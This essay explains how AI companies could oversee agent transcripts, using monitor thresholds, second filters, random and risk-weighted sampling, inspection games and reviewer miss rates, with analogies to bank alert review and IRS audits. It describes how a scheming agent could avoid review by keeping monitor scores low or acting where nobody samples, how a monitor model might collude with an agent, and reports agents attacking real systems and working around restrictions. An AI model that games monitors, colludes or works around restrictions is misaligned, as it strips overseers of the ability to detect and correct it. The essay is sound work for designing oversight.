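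Banks also use second filters, and they face the same loss of true cases. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank that passes transactions through 70 to 100 fixed rules and then has a model score some of the resulting alerts from 1 to 100. In one version of the system, the bank automatically closes the alerts with the lowest scores, and a dedicated team checks the closed alerts because otherwise nobody would see the true cases among them. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank, cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If reviewing everything would have found the other 20%, the bank gave up a fifth of its detections to save half of the work.

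Investigating a case can also take much longer than reading it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, about ten times the government's estimate. If an AI company needed that long to investigate each of the five or six harmful transcripts in the example, the investigations would take about 120 hours, more than six times as long as the first reading of all 56 transcripts.

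### The budget that researchers assume

Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are working against their operators, has commonly assumed that people can check between one and a few actions in every hundred. In the example, 1% would be 10,000 transcripts a week. People could then read practically everything the monitor flags, so the company wouldn't need the second filter, and detection would stay at 80% before any mistakes by readers. A company whose staff can read only about 50 transcripts a week needs the second filter, which lowers detection by 24 percentage points.

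Published practice is much closer to the second case. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, at least a hundred times less than researchers usually assume. But the two figures have different denominators. Control researchers usually count actions or short tasks within one experiment, while the published estimates count transcripts, and a transcript may contain hundreds of actions.

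The figures also cover different kinds of work. A researcher's 1% might apply to a single deployment in which an AI could do serious damage, while the published estimates average over everything the companies' internal agents do, much of it trivial. If a company identified 5,000 high-stakes transcripts a week and used all 50 of its reviews on them, it would review 1% of its high-stakes work. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily for similar reasons. If all 10 harmful transcripts in the example came from a high-stakes group of 50,000, the monitor would raise only about 500 false alarms in that group, and precision would rise from 0.08% to 1.6%. This improvement depends on the company correctly identifying where the harm is.

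### Moving the threshold

A monitor usually gives each transcript a score, and the company flags transcripts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful transcripts but also more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful transcripts flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold changes. Both shares are zero when the monitor flags nothing and 100% when it flags everything. Between these points, the curve shows the false alarm rate the company must accept for each level of detection.

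The next table gives invented figures for three thresholds on the same monitor. The middle threshold is the one in the example so far. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the second filter works equally well at all three.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Harmful and harmless flagged | Left after the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 4 and 1,000 | 2.8 and 5 |
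| Middle | 80% | 1% | 8 and 10,000 | 5.6 and 50 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 9.5 and 100,000 | 6.7 and 500 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches four more harmful transcripts, with about 2,250 additional false alarms for each. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 60,000 false alarms for each further harmful transcript caught. The ratio rises because the remaining harmful transcripts look more and more like ordinary work.

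If the company has no second filter and its staff can read only 1,000 flags a week, lowering the threshold may reduce detection. At the high threshold, they can read nearly all the flags and would see about four harmful transcripts. At the middle threshold, they can read only a tenth of the flags and would see fewer than one harmful transcript if they picked at random. Reading the highest scores first would avoid this loss, but they would then read the same 1,000 transcripts at either threshold, so the audit budget in effect sets the threshold. A second filter lets the company set it lower, since the middle threshold then leaves only 56 cases to read.

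Whoever chooses the threshold also responds to incentives. Baer (2017) told a US House committee that bank compliance officers have strong reasons to trigger as many alerts and file as many reports as possible. If a customer turns out to be a criminal, an earlier report protects the bank, and nobody measures whether the reports were useful. Financial institutions then filed almost two million reports a year. In the 2024 fiscal year they filed 4.7 million, according to the ABA Banking Journal. An AI company that sets its own threshold has the opposite incentive, because each extra flag takes up staff time and a short list of flags looks reassuring.

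A better monitor can improve both rates at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* cites a study in which AI models produced 30% fewer false positives than traditional rules and detected 25% more high-risk cases. In the example, a 30% cut would still leave 7,000 false alarms.

### Filters that make the same mistakes

The second filter reduced 10,000 false alarms to 50 because it kept only 0.5% of the harmless transcripts *that the monitor had already flagged*. If testers had instead measured its false-positive rate on ordinary transcripts, they might also have found 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million. If the filter's mistakes were independent of the monitor's, it would still keep about 50 of the 10,000 false alarms. But both may well flag the same harmless transcripts, such as authorised security work that looks like an attack. In the worst case,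 all 5,000 of the filter's mistakes would be among the monitor's 10,000, and people would have to read about 5,000 false alarms instead of 50.

Shared misses have a different effect, which depends on how the company combines the two programs. If a transcript reaches people only when both programs flag it, overlapping misses do no extra damage, because the filter mostly misses transcripts that the monitor has already missed. With catch rates of 80% and 70%, 7 of the 10 harmful transcripts would reach people if the misses overlapped completely, compared with 5.6 if they were unrelated. A company may instead run a second monitor as a backup, so that a flag from either one is enough. With the same rates and unrelated misses, the pair would catch 9.4 of the 10. If the weaker monitor caught only transcripts that the stronger one also caught, the pair would catch 8, and the backup would add false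 alarms without catching any more harmful transcripts.

Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. The monitors would have caught all of them except the one involving Claude Mythos 5. In that incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and this reasoning persuaded the monitor. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without what had come before, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So whether a monitor repeats an agent's mistake may depend on what it reads as well as on which model it is.

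### A trusted monitor or a stronger one

A trusted monitor, meaning one that its operators assume is not working against them, is usually a weaker model than the agent. It may miss problems in complicated work and flag harmless work that it doesn't understand. A model as capable as the agent should do better on both counts, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent. If the agent is scheming, the monitor might be scheming too and deliberately not flag the agent's actions.

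Suppose a trusted monitor would flag 60% of a scheming agent's harmful transcripts, while a stronger model would flag 90% if it were honest and none if it covered for the agent. The stronger model then catches more on average only if the chance of a cover-up is below one third. That chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the agent is scheming. Even if only 1% of models scheme, another copy of a scheming agent's model is far more than 1% likely to scheme too, because it has had the same training. For careless or overeager agents, a deliberate cover-up is much less of a concern, so the stronger monitor is usually the better choice.

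After OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its coding agents, a reader raised the risk that the monitor would cover up for them. The OpenAI researcher who replied agreed that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion. But he thought that, on balance, it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misalignment OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. In reply to another question, he said that OpenAI's models currently seemed unable to control their written-out reasoning, so in the near term he expected monitors to notice if a model was planning to evade them.

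His answer is reasonable for the misconduct OpenAI has found. It is a weaker reason to dismiss scheming, because OpenAI relied partly on the monitors whose honesty is in question to learn what kinds of misconduct its agents commit. If a powerful monitor were hiding the agents' scheming, the company would still see plenty of overeager agents and no schemers. OpenAI also runs older models as monitors, which provides a partial check. They are less likely to share the newest model's goals, but also less likely to understand its most complicated work.

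The company could run both kinds of monitor instead of choosing one, but it would get more false alarms. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would flag about 19,900 harmless transcripts a week in the example, instead of 10,000. The company would need twice as many readers or a stricter second filter, and it would have to decide whether it trusted the model that ran the filter.

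## Choosing which transcripts to read

A company that doesn't fully trust its monitors can have people read some transcripts that no monitor picked, but this leaves less of the audit budget for the transcripts that look most suspicious. Staff could sample transcripts at random from everything the agents produce, read a larger share of the riskier kinds of work, or start with the transcripts that have the highest monitor scores. They could also combine these methods, for instance by reading mostly high-scoring transcripts plus a few random ones that the monitor didn't flag. The choice affects which harmful transcripts they are likely to find and what the company can conclude if they find none.

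### The chance of reading an incriminating transcript

Random selection is the easiest method to analyse. Suppose staff read a share *f* of all transcripts, and a plot has left *k* incriminating transcripts, any one of which would expose it. The chance of missing a particular one is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of reading at least one is therefore:

P(at least one read) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

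| Share of transcripts read | Chance with 1 incriminating transcript | Chance with 1,000 | Number needed for a 50% chance | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Over 99.9% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% | About 6,900 | About 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | About 690,000 | About 3 million |

The top row is close to the rate control researchers usually assume. The bottom row is roughly Anthropic's rate if it picked the 50 transcripts it reads each week at random. A plot that leaves 100 incriminating transcripts a week would have a 95% chance of being exposed within three weeks at the top rate. The chance would take more than 130 years to reach 50% at the bottom rate.

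The formula assumes independence, meaning that each incriminating transcript has the same chance of selection whether or not staff have picked any of the others. Drawing single transcripts at random from a very large pool nearly meets this assumption. But staff may prefer to choose 1% of the agents and read everything those agents did, because related transcripts are easier to understand together. If a single agent produced all 299 incriminating transcripts, this method would reduce the chance of reading any of them from 95% to 1%.

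The formula also assumes that reading one incriminating transcript is enough to reveal the plot. If a reader needed to see two, a plot with 69 such transcripts would have a 15% chance of being discovered at a review rate of 1%, and a plot with 299 would have an 80% chance. Readers can also fail to recognise what they see. If one transcript is enough but readers independently recognise only 70% of the incriminating transcripts they read, *f* falls to 0.7%, and the chance of discovery with 299 transcripts is 88%. Reading more transcripts doesn't help if the agent's disguise would fool every reader.

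### What a year without a find can show

Suppose staff read *n* random transcripts and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all transcripts is harmful, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Staff who read 50 random transcripts a week read 2,600 in a year. If none of those is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is 3/2,600, or about 0.115%. That share of 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of the estimates for Anthropic, is about 58,000. The true number could be zero, but if it were 58,000 every week, staff would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a year of reading.

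A tighter bound requires many more readings. To lower the bound to 1,000 harmful transcripts a week, staff would need to read 150,000 transcripts without finding a harmful one. That would take 58 years at 50 transcripts a week, or about a year for 25 people spending 20 minutes on each. A large AI company could afford this if it thought the result was worth the money. Even if the bound were that low, 1,000 transcripts a week may be more than enough for a serious plot.

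Finding one harmful transcript would be much more informative. One in a random sample of 2,600 would suggest about 19,000 a week, so the company should treat it as a sign of a common problem.

The bound also depends on how reliably readers recognise harmful transcripts. If they recognise only 70% of them, it rises from 58,000 to about 82,000 a week. It covers only the transcripts staff could have drawn, so it leaves out any work the company didn't log.

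None of this works when a monitor chooses the transcripts. The rule relies on the chance of finding nothing being (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is true only if harmful transcripts are as likely to be picked as harmless ones. Suppose there are 58,000 harmful transcripts a week and the monitor scores all of them as routine. Staff who read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts will find nothing harmful, however long they continue, so finding nothing puts no upper limit on *p*.

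The share of harmful transcripts among those the monitor scores highest can't be used to estimate the share among all transcripts. If 5 of the top 50 are harmful, the company knows only that at least 5 of its 50 million transcripts are, not that 10% are. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is still the best way to catch harm that the monitor can recognise, and staff can act on those five immediately.

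A company could instead draw its 50 weekly readings at random from the flagged transcripts. If the monitor flagged 100,000 transcripts a week and reviewers found nothing harmful in a year, the upper bound would be about 115 harmful transcripts a week among those flagged. That would help the company judge the flags, but it wouldn't cover anything the monitor had missed.

### Sampling by risk class

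Staff can also divide transcripts into classes by how much damage the agent could have done, and sample at random within each class. If they spend all 50 weekly readings on 5,000 high-stakes transcripts, as in the earlier example, finding no harmful transcripts in a year gives the same bound of 0.115%, but that now corresponds to only about six harmful transcripts a week. The company would learn nothing about the other transcripts, so its readings could not expose a plot that left traces only there.

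To learn about all the classes, staff have to read some transcripts from each. They can still read more of the riskier work, but they can't then simply add up what they find. In this example with invented figures, agents produce a million transcripts in a week:

| Class | Transcripts | Share read | Number read | Harmful ones found | Each find stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
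| High-risk work | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Other work | 950,000 | 0.05% | 475 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Staff found four harmful transcripts among 975. If they treated this as a simple random sample, they would estimate about 4,100 in the million. That is too high, because they looked hardest where harm was most common. The correction is to count each find as 1 divided by the probability of selecting it, which gives an estimate of 2,300:

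Estimated number of harmful transcripts = sum of 1/*p*ᵢ over the harmful transcripts read

Inverse-probability weighting, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each harmful transcript that staff select as 1/*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of selecting transcript *i*. A harmful transcript with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the estimate 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The same is true at any other probability above zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true number of harmful transcripts.

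Any single estimate can still be far off. If staff had found no harmful transcripts in the other work, the estimate would have been 300, and if they had found two, it would have been 4,300. Weighting also can't correct for harmful transcripts that staff could never have selected, because these add nothing to the estimate when each should add 1 on average. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts therefore can't give an unbiased total, but adding a small random sample of the rest makes one possible.

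A company can weight automated scans the same way if it records the sampling probabilities. At Anthropic's rates, for example, one harmful request found in the category sampled at 0.2% would represent about 500 such requests.

### How the US tax authority chooses its audits

Every year, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has to choose a few tax returns to audit from a very large number. It audits suspicious returns and a much smaller random set for research. For the targeted audits, software scores each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and returns with high scores are more likely to be selected.

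In June 2026 the IRS (2026) published its latest audit figures, which run to the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Over tax years 2015 to 2023, the IRS audited 0.36% of individual returns. Tax year 2021 is the latest for which the usual deadline for opening an audit has passed. The rates for that year varied widely with income:

| Income reported for tax year 2021 | Share of returns audited |
|---|---|
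| $1 to $25,000 | 0.5% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.2% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.3% |

The audit rate is higher for the lowest incomes than for middle incomes, probably because the IRS audits more of the returns that claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The number of audits also doesn't measure how thorough they were, and the same is true of the number of transcripts read. Many audits are fairly shallow. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS closed 497,621 audits, 81% of them by letter. The 19% that it did face to face produced 71% of the additional tax it recommended.

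*Tax Gap* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report on the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time, puts the sample for the random audits at about 45,000 returns for 2001, when the programme began, and about 4,000 for 2021. Of those 4,000, the IRS drew 1,500 at random within groups covering all individual taxpayers. It chose the other 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax by a large amount. Only the 1,500 resemble random readings of unflagged transcripts, and they are few compared with the half a million audits the IRS closes in a year.

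Random audits are unpopular because they burden people who have done nothing wrong, but the IRS uses them to estimate how much income individuals fail to report and to build the main formula that scores returns for targeted audits. Targeted audits can't easily serve either purpose, and Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS doesn't use their results for either. If it trained the formula only on returns that an earlier version had chosen, it would have no examples of the cheating that version had overlooked. An AI company that retrained its monitor only on flags its staff had confirmed would have the same problem.

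The smaller research sample has made some of these estimates less certain. The IRS used to include more than 2,500 returns with the credit for low-paid workers in the sample and now includes fewer than 500 a year. If the 1,500 returns were a simple random sample, then by the rule of three, a tax dodge used on about 320,000 of the 161 million individual returns would have a 5% chance of not appearing in it.

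Good sampling can't correct for what auditors miss. From the underreporting by individual taxpayers that auditors found in its research samples, the IRS extrapolated a total of $145 billion a year. A statistical adjustment for what the auditors had probably missed raised the estimate to $278 billion. GAO criticised the agency for not studying why its auditors miss so much. An AI company that weighted its sample of transcripts correctly but ignored what its readers missed could underestimate harm by a similar factor, or by much more if its agents were hiding it.

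The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year than in the year before, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff* reports that audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025. The agency's chief executive defends its record by saying that technology now helps it choose audits more efficiently. That may be true for a while, but in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), IRS officials warn that fewer audits may leave too little data to train new selection models reliably, or to retrain old ones when tax law changes.

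### Mixing high scores with random cases

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested how much an agency gives up by adding random cases to targeted ones. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew, to compare methods of selecting 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. They also used each method to estimate the average adjustment across the whole pool. They ran every method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

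In the table, bias is the distance between a method's average estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of its estimates over the 20 runs. An audit counts as fruitless if it changed the tax by less than $200.

| How the method chose and estimated | Tax found | Fruitless audits | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted adjustments, estimate from a model | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
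| About 10% random and the rest highest, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same mixture, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 38% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Random with higher chances for riskier returns, inverse-probability weights | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Random selection found less than a third as much tax as the best method. But making a tenth of the audits random reduced the tax found by only about 5% and the bias of the model's estimate by more than half. The weighted method found about as much tax as this mixture and had almost no bias. Henderson and colleagues prefer it because US agencies generally need estimates that are unbiased by design.

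Unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. The weighted method's estimates had a spread of 31%, so a single estimate could easily be off by a third. The model-based estimate from the mixture was biased but would usually have been closer to the truth, which is a reason for an AI company to use the model. However, the model has to predict what is in the transcripts that nobody read, and a scheming agent would try to make those predictions wrong. Tax agencies have less of this problem, because taxpayers who hide income don't usually design their returns around one scoring model.

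The experiment's conditions also favored random selection. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns needed a correction of at least $200, and the methods could audit up to 6% of the pool. Harmful transcripts are presumably far rarer, and AI companies read a far smaller share.

Suppose staff read 50 transcripts a week and pick ten of them at random from those the monitor didn't flag, which makes 520 random readings a year. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain some kind of misconduct, staff have a 99% chance of reading at least one case within the year. If 0.1% do, the chance is about 41%, and if one in 100,000 does, it is about 0.5%. Random readings at this scale can therefore reveal a common problem that the monitor doesn't recognise, but they are very unlikely to reveal a rare one.

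If staff read ten random transcripts a week, they have to skip ten suspicious ones. In the earlier example, two filters left 56 cases, of which about one in ten was harmful. Skipping ten of those would miss about one harmful transcript a week, or fewer if staff skipped the ones with the lowest scores. A company that knew it had that much harm among its top cases should probably read all of them first. A company that finds nothing among its highest scores week after week would miss much less by skipping some, and has more reason to wonder what the monitor is missing. Planting flaws in transcripts would measure how often the monitor misses the kinds of harm that testers thought of, but random reading can also turn up kinds they didn't expect.

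### Why selection should be unpredictable

The statistics so far assume that the location of harmful transcripts in the record doesn't depend on who reads it. An agent trying to hide harmful actions would choose where to act partly by guessing where people will look. Game theorists study this kind of contest as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and wants to avoid being caught.

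In a simple example, staff can check one of two systems each week. An agent could do $4 million of damage to the payments system or $1 million to a test system, and a check always prevents the damage. The agent knows how often staff check each system but not which one they will check this week, and it attacks the system where it expects to do more damage.

| Chance of checking payments / test system | Expected damage from attacking payments | Expected damage from attacking the test system | What the agent attacks |
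|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | $0 | $1 million | Test system |
| 50% / 50% | $2 million | $0.5 million | Payments |
| 80% / 20% | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | Either |

Always checking the payments system, the more valuable of the two, leaves the other one open, while choosing by coin toss checks payments too rarely. Staff do best by checking payments 80% of the time, which limits the expected damage from an attack to $0.8 million. If the agent could predict each week's choice, it would always attack the unchecked system, and the expected damage would double to $1.6 million.

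Staff should read more transcripts of high-stakes work, but every kind of work should have some chance of selection. Reading only the transcripts with the highest monitor scores breaks this rule, and an agent that can guess how the monitor will score it can avoid review by keeping its score low. It can't avoid a random draw this way if staff make the draw after the run has finished and the agent has no access to the list.

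Selection can also deter harm, even in cases that nobody inspects. Suppose someone gains *G* from breaking a rule undetected, loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability *p*. Breaking the rule has a negative expected value when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If *p* is 1%, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. At the IRS's audit rate of 0.3%, it must be more than about 330 times the gain, and at 0.0001%, about a million times.

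Ordinary tax penalties are far below 330 times the unpaid tax, yet the IRS estimates that taxpayers voluntarily pay about 85% of their taxes on time. Honesty and habit surely explain some of this, but audits are also only a small part of the IRS's checking. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency received 4.5 billion reports of payments to people from employers, banks and others, which its computers match against tax returns. The matching programme closed 987,460 cases that year, about twice the number of audits. IRS officials told GAO that people have more reason to report income accurately when they know it has also been reported to the agency. A cheap automatic check of every case against an independent record may therefore deter more than a close reading of a few cases.

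To be deterred by inspections, a person has to know that they happen and roughly how often, expect a penalty that matters to them, and be able to weigh it against the gain and hold back. Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor interviewed by WNYC, compares auditors to "a cop on the beat", whom drivers have to know about before they slow down. Reading transcripts at random can catch an AI agent misbehaving whether or not it meets these conditions.

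The inspector should publish how often it inspects but hide how it chooses. The IRS does roughly this, publishing audit rates by income, but according to GAO it may withhold details of its AI tools that would reveal how it enforces tax law. Committing to a rate in advance also helps, because when inspections find nothing for a long time, managers have good reason to spend the money elsewhere, and a patient rule-breaker can wait until they do.

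## What human reviewers notice

After choosing a transcript, staff still have to understand what it shows. The examples so far assumed that readers recognise the harm in 70% of the harmful transcripts they open. No AI company has published a measured rate, so the evidence has to come from similar work, such as searching X-ray images for weapons, approving agents' commands or checking agents' scientific analyses.

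### How long reading takes

At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read the 7,230-word log that five agents left after answering one geography question. If every transcript takes 30 minutes, the 50 that Anthropic's researchers read each week take 25 hours. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 weekly flags would take 50,000 hours, or 40 hours each for 1,250 people. Reading 50 million transcripts, the low estimate of the weekly total, would take 25 million hours.

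The time needed to review a transcript varies widely. A brief subagent run might take five minutes to read, while some of the runs behind the incidents of 2026 lasted 10 to 34 hours. A person reading ten times as fast as the agent worked would need between 1 and 3.4 hours for each of those runs.

| Time per transcript | 50 transcripts | 100,000 flags | 50 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 hours | 210 full-time readers | 104,000 full-time readers |
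| 30 minutes | 25 hours | 1,250 full-time readers | 625,000 full-time readers |
| 3.4 hours | 170 hours | 8,500 full-time readers | 4.25 million full-time readers |

A large AI company could afford 210 people to skim every flag, but no company could have people read everything. The number of transcripts read is also a poor measure of how carefully people read them. In 25 hours, researchers could skim 300 transcripts, spend half an hour on each of 50, or work through seven of the longest runs.

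### Why people miss rare things

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures. At 1%, each person searched 2,000 pictures, 20 of which contained a tool. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures had one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Participants also decided much faster that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

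Haste explains some of the misses. In easy searches, people get used to pressing the "absent" button and catch many of their mistakes if they can change their answer. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in harder searches, neither a chance to correct the answer nor a forced delay solved the problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention.

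Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it among people who had just learned to screen luggage. Radiologists also miss more and raise fewer false alarms when tumours are rare, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

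The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases, but they spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. People who review agent transcripts may have a similar problem. If almost every real case in the queue is an overeager agent working around a restriction, reviewers will probably get good at noticing overeagerness but stay poor at noticing deliberate sabotage.

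None of these experiments used transcripts. A reader spends minutes or hours on a transcript, not seconds, and may know why a monitor flagged it, so the miss rates are unlikely to be the same. If the same tendency does apply, filters help readers notice harm as well as saving them time. In the earlier example, about one in ten transcripts was harmful after two filters, compared with one in 100,000 before them. Readers would at least find a harmful transcript now and then, although psychologists still count 10% as low prevalence.

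### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents do a similar task to reviewers, but faster. By default, Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Another Anthropic post from 2026 reported that users approved roughly 93% of requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

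A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they don't agree to everything. But many had chosen to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

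Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers had less reason than usual to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. They were also there to write code, whereas a safety reviewer's job is to look for trouble. People may do much better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game about approving agents' commands. In 40,000 plays, people let through about a third of the malicious commands. The two tests used different commands, so we can't attribute the gap between missing 86% and missing a third to attention alone. The game's author also concedes that several commands were ambiguous, because their danger depended on how the user had set up the computer. A person who reads a flagged action without its context has the same difficulty.

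People can also defer too much to a machine's judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Passi and Singh point out that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users get complacent. In laboratory experiments, people sorted patterns into good and bad with an AI as second reader. The AI improved their performance when half of the patterns were bad but made it worse when only 10% were. A transcript reviewer may too readily approve whatever a monitor scored as mild. It is just as easy to dismiss a real alarm after opening hundreds of false ones, because the reviewer has learned to expect another.

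### What a biology laboratory found

Even attentive reviewers would miss some faults, because those faults look like competent work. In fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, published in July 2026, Passi and Singh followed a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They describe three ways for people to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it during the run, and steering it with instructions beforehand.

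Auditing revealed that the agent had in effect copied one fruit fly's data to represent the others. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The lead researcher called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The same researcher used a simple graph for monitoring. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, he knows within seconds that something went wrong earlier in the analysis, without reading the log.

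A graph can look fine even when the analysis behind it is wrong. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame, one frame off. The code still runs without errors, and the lines on the graph still alternate. An agent trying to corrupt a study could introduce this kind of error, and a reader who found it would have little reason to suspect intent.

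Passi and Singh present the graph as an example of live monitoring, but the team ran its agents and examined the records afterwards instead of watching continuously. The example is therefore better evidence of what a useful quick check looks like than of whether people can keep up with a running agent.

Steering the agent meant deciding how much of the method to spell out in the prompt. A detailed prompt can prevent mistakes that the scientist foresees, but the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. A sparse prompt left more choices to the agent, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt used more tokens and so cost more. Neither kind of prompt shows whether the agent followed the method, so someone still has to check.

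The fieldwork covers a single team and gives no miss rate, and general safety reviewers may lack the expertise that these biologists had.

### Reading a summary instead

People can review many more transcripts by reading AI summaries. Suppose a summary takes two minutes to read. In the 25 hours that 50 full transcripts would take, staff could read 750 summaries. Suppose also that the summary of a harmful transcript includes the incriminating detail half of the time, and that readers then recognise it 70% of the time. Staff would catch 35% of the harmful cases whose summaries they read, compared with 70% if they read the full transcripts. But they would cover 15 times as many transcripts, so they would catch 7.5 times as many harmful cases if those cases were spread evenly.

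The real gain would be smaller, because the monitor has already put the most suspicious transcripts first and the next 700 should contain fewer harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that the summaries omit details at random. If they always omit the same kind of detail, staff will miss every case that depends on it, however many summaries they read. In the fruit-fly task, a summary might have reported that the agent compared average speeds with the light on and off, and that the results fell within tolerance. A reader would have had no reason to open the transcript.

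Who writes the summary also matters. Passi and Singh warn against relying on an agent's own account of why it acted, because such accounts can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Having a separate model write the summary is safer, but that model can adopt the agent's version of events, as Anthropic's monitor did when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation.

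A partial remedy is to reorganise the record instead of paraphrasing it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a program that groups an agent's instructions, actions and results by task and links each item to its place in the original. The program does this without a language model, so an agent can't manipulate it into producing a false account. Sun and colleagues then asked eight AI models to find the decisions a user should check. In one of their experiments, they had altered five behaviours of a piece of software in ways that its existing tests didn't catch, for example by scoring answers on similarity when the documentation required an exact match.

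In most settings, the models found more of the important decisions, and better evidence for them, with the organised view than with the raw material. They still missed a lot, and no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures on records from real users' sessions. The readers in these tests were AI models, so we don't yet know how much the organised view would help people. Passi and Singh recommend a similar tool for people, which lets a user click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it.

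### Planted cases for reviewers

A company can measure how much its reviewers miss by slipping transcripts with known problems into their queue. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a similar test at a breast-screening service in Boston. He and his colleagues added 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, to the radiologists' normal work. They added only one or two a week, so cancer stayed about as rare as the radiologists were used to. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 30% from this team's work with radiologists.

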